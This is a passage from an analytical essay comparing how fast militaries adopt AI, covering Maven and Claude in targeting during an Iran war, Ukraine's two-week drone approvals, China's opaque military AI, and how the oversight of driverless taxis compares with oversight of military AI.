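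Kane and Chaudhry write that the military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), commentators have exaggerated Claude's part, and Maven was the more important system. In Lindsay's description, which falls between these two, Maven's algorithms find possible targets and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. By all three accounts, the military was using a language model in lethal operations little more than three years after ChatGPT's release. This is the best evidence for Sullivan's claim of rapid adoption.

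No published inquiry has established that AI contributed to the bombing of the school in Minab. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Democratic senators asked Hegseth in March whether the military had used AI to select the target. The New York Times then reported, according to Vision of Humanity, that a preliminary inquiry blamed outdated intelligence. Officials later told the press that staff had relied too much on AI. Both explanations could be true. If a database still lists a school as part of a naval base, software that moves the entry up a target list doesn't introduce the error, but it may leave people less time to notice it.

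### Two-week approvals in Ukraine

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told him. Sullivan quotes the head of Brave1, which runs the Test in Ukraine programme, advertising that foreign arms companies wouldn't have to wait months for testing permits.

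Most of these drones are only partly autonomous. Their most common AI feature is terminal guidance, in which a pilot chooses the target and the drone keeps flying towards it if jamming cuts the radio link. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, a unit that needed ten drones to reach their targets would have to launch about 67 without the software and 13 with it. An army short of drones and pilots would want that software quickly even if it could be sued when the software failed.

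Ukraine's record suggests that war speeds up deployment more than protection from lawsuits does. Approval there took years before 2022, though nothing suggests that the armed forces were much easier to sue then. The war made delay more dangerous. American examples suggest the same pattern. In 2012 the US Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, to meet an urgent need. It flew a year later, but the Pentagon didn't clear it for operations until 2019, although the American military had at least as much protection from lawsuits as it does now. Later, LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, went from contract to combat in less than a year as the United States went to war with Iran.

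Immunity from lawsuits could still make such speed possible. A defence ministry that had to compensate everyone hurt by an untested drone might not approve one in two weeks, even while its country was being invaded. But the American example shows that an army can have this immunity and still be very slow.

Short tests also don't always mean less care. When a guidance module fails, the result is usually a lost drone and a missed vehicle, and most of that loss falls on the unit that chose the module. A two-week test would be much harder to justify for a drone that chose its own targets near a village. Ukraine is more cautious about handing the whole task to AI. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the available fully autonomous systems.

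### What can be shown about China

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its military AI has no public record in large-scale combat. Its purchases are partly visible, and in 2025 Reuters found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a tender shows only that an army wants to buy something, and many projects never reach the troops.

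Chinese military experts don't sound especially reckless. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of their journal articles in 2024 and found that they share many of American officers' worries, including poor data, inadequate testing and systems commanders couldn't trust. Steckler reports that China is also training soldiers to deceive enemy AI, which suggests that its officers take the technology's weaknesses seriously. But scholars may write more cautiously than their leaders act.

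There are no public figures on how many targeting systems China uses, how many its officials have rejected or how often the systems make mistakes. So outsiders can't tell whether China has deployed AI earlier or with less care than the United States. This matters because the Pentagon justifies its own speed partly by describing military AI as a race.

### Driverless taxis

The driverless taxi is a useful civilian comparison because its errors can kill people who never agreed to use it. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. In a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in that result, but outsiders can check much of it because the federal road safety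 regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021 and publishes the data.

These miles are still too few to show that the cars cause fewer deaths. If human drivers have r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles at that rate without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. In 2016 the research organisation RAND used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death for it to be 95% confident that they were safer than human drivers.

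Testing the accuracy of targeting software could take far fewer cases, because misidentifications are probably much more common than road deaths. If investigators checked 300 randomly chosen strikes and found no misidentified target, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. The United States carried out more than 12,000 strikes in 38 days. The public has no error rate for Maven, even though there are enough cases to estimate one. Investigators would have to find out what was really at each site, which is difficult in enemy territory, and the Pentagon would have to publish the results.

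Outsiders can also find faults in driverless taxis for themselves. In 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, filmed Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The school district counted at least 19 incidents, some of them after Waymo had tried to fix the software, and asked the company to stop driving during bus pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, but it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after the federal regulator opened an investigation.

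| | Driverless taxis in California | Maven | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Years on public roads with safety drivers, then state permits | Exercises and military tests, mostly unpublished | A check of several hundred names, according to anonymous officers |
| Publication of errors | Companies must report crashes | A few figures in the press | No official figures |
| Power to suspend | State and federal regulators, courts, the company | The chain of command; Congress can cut funding | The chain of command and the government |

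Permits and compulsory reports matter at least as much as lawsuits here. California's regulator suspended Cruise within weeks of its accident in 2023, before any court had decided what the company owed. Companies have been careless where such checks were weak. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, a state that had attracted developers with light rules. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Arizona suspended the company's tests eight days later. Federal investigators eventually published a second-by-second account of what the software had detected, whereas the survivors of a mistaken air strike have no comparable investigator.

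The comparison is unfair to armies in one respect, because stopping can be more dangerous for them. A driverless taxi that can't interpret its surroundings can usually stop and lose its passengers only a few minutes, while a commander who stops an attack may let an enemy fire first. That risk could justify accepting more errors in combat, but it doesn't explain why an army should publish fewer of its errors afterward.

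### Do armies absorb AI slowly?

Sullivan writes that AI is in "a full sprint" on the battlefield while it moves slowly through civilian institutions. Lindsay comes close to the opposite view in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023). Drawing on the economics of AI, he argues that software has lowered the cost of prediction, so success depends on plentiful, representative data and people who can judge what to do with the predictions. Companies do well with AI when they have many similar cases to learn from and a clear goal. Wars are rare, their goals are disputed, and the enemy tries to corrupt the data. In an example from Steckler, US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

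Lindsay also raises an old objection about testing. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. He argued that nobody could test the shield's software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Engineers had often made military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a nuclear attack would be over within 90 minutes. The same objection applies to any AI system meant for a short, sudden war, but it is weaker in Ukraine, where a long war has let developers update Delta, the army's battlefield information system, within days.

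From this, Lindsay predicts that armies will use AI mostly in their more orderly work, and that they will have to build more procedures around it. Several facts fit this prediction. The Pentagon's most widely used AI tool is an office chatbot. A programme called Replicator was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered hundreds. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a US warship's captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat, an unnamed defence official told Steckler. Presumably his concern was the risk to his own crew if the update failed, not lawsuits.

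Other facts fit Sullivan's argument better. Maven entered operations within a year, a language model was helping to choose targets by early 2026, and Ukraine cut its approval time to two weeks. Lindsay joked in 2023 that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be, which already seems too sceptical. He also wrote, as one civilian example, that ride services still needed a human driver's judgement in crowded streets. Waymo's cars now drive there without a human driver, although remote staff help them in difficult situations.

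In the Georgia Tech article, Lindsay argues that the military could use Claude in Iran only because it had spent decades building an organisation to collect intelligence, assess targets, coordinate attacks and judge the damage. That is plausible but hard to disprove, since he can attribute any success or failure to the strength of the organisation. A fairer test would be to find an army that used AI well without such an organisation. Ukraine comes closest, though it has had years of war in which to build one.

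The two views conflict less if they describe different steps of adoption. An army may need many years to build a targeting organisation and connect its data, as Lindsay says, but only months to add a new model after that, as Sullivan says. Maven was more than eight years old when the war with Iran began, and its users had adjusted to it through repeated exercises. The Pentagon then replaced Claude in Maven within months.
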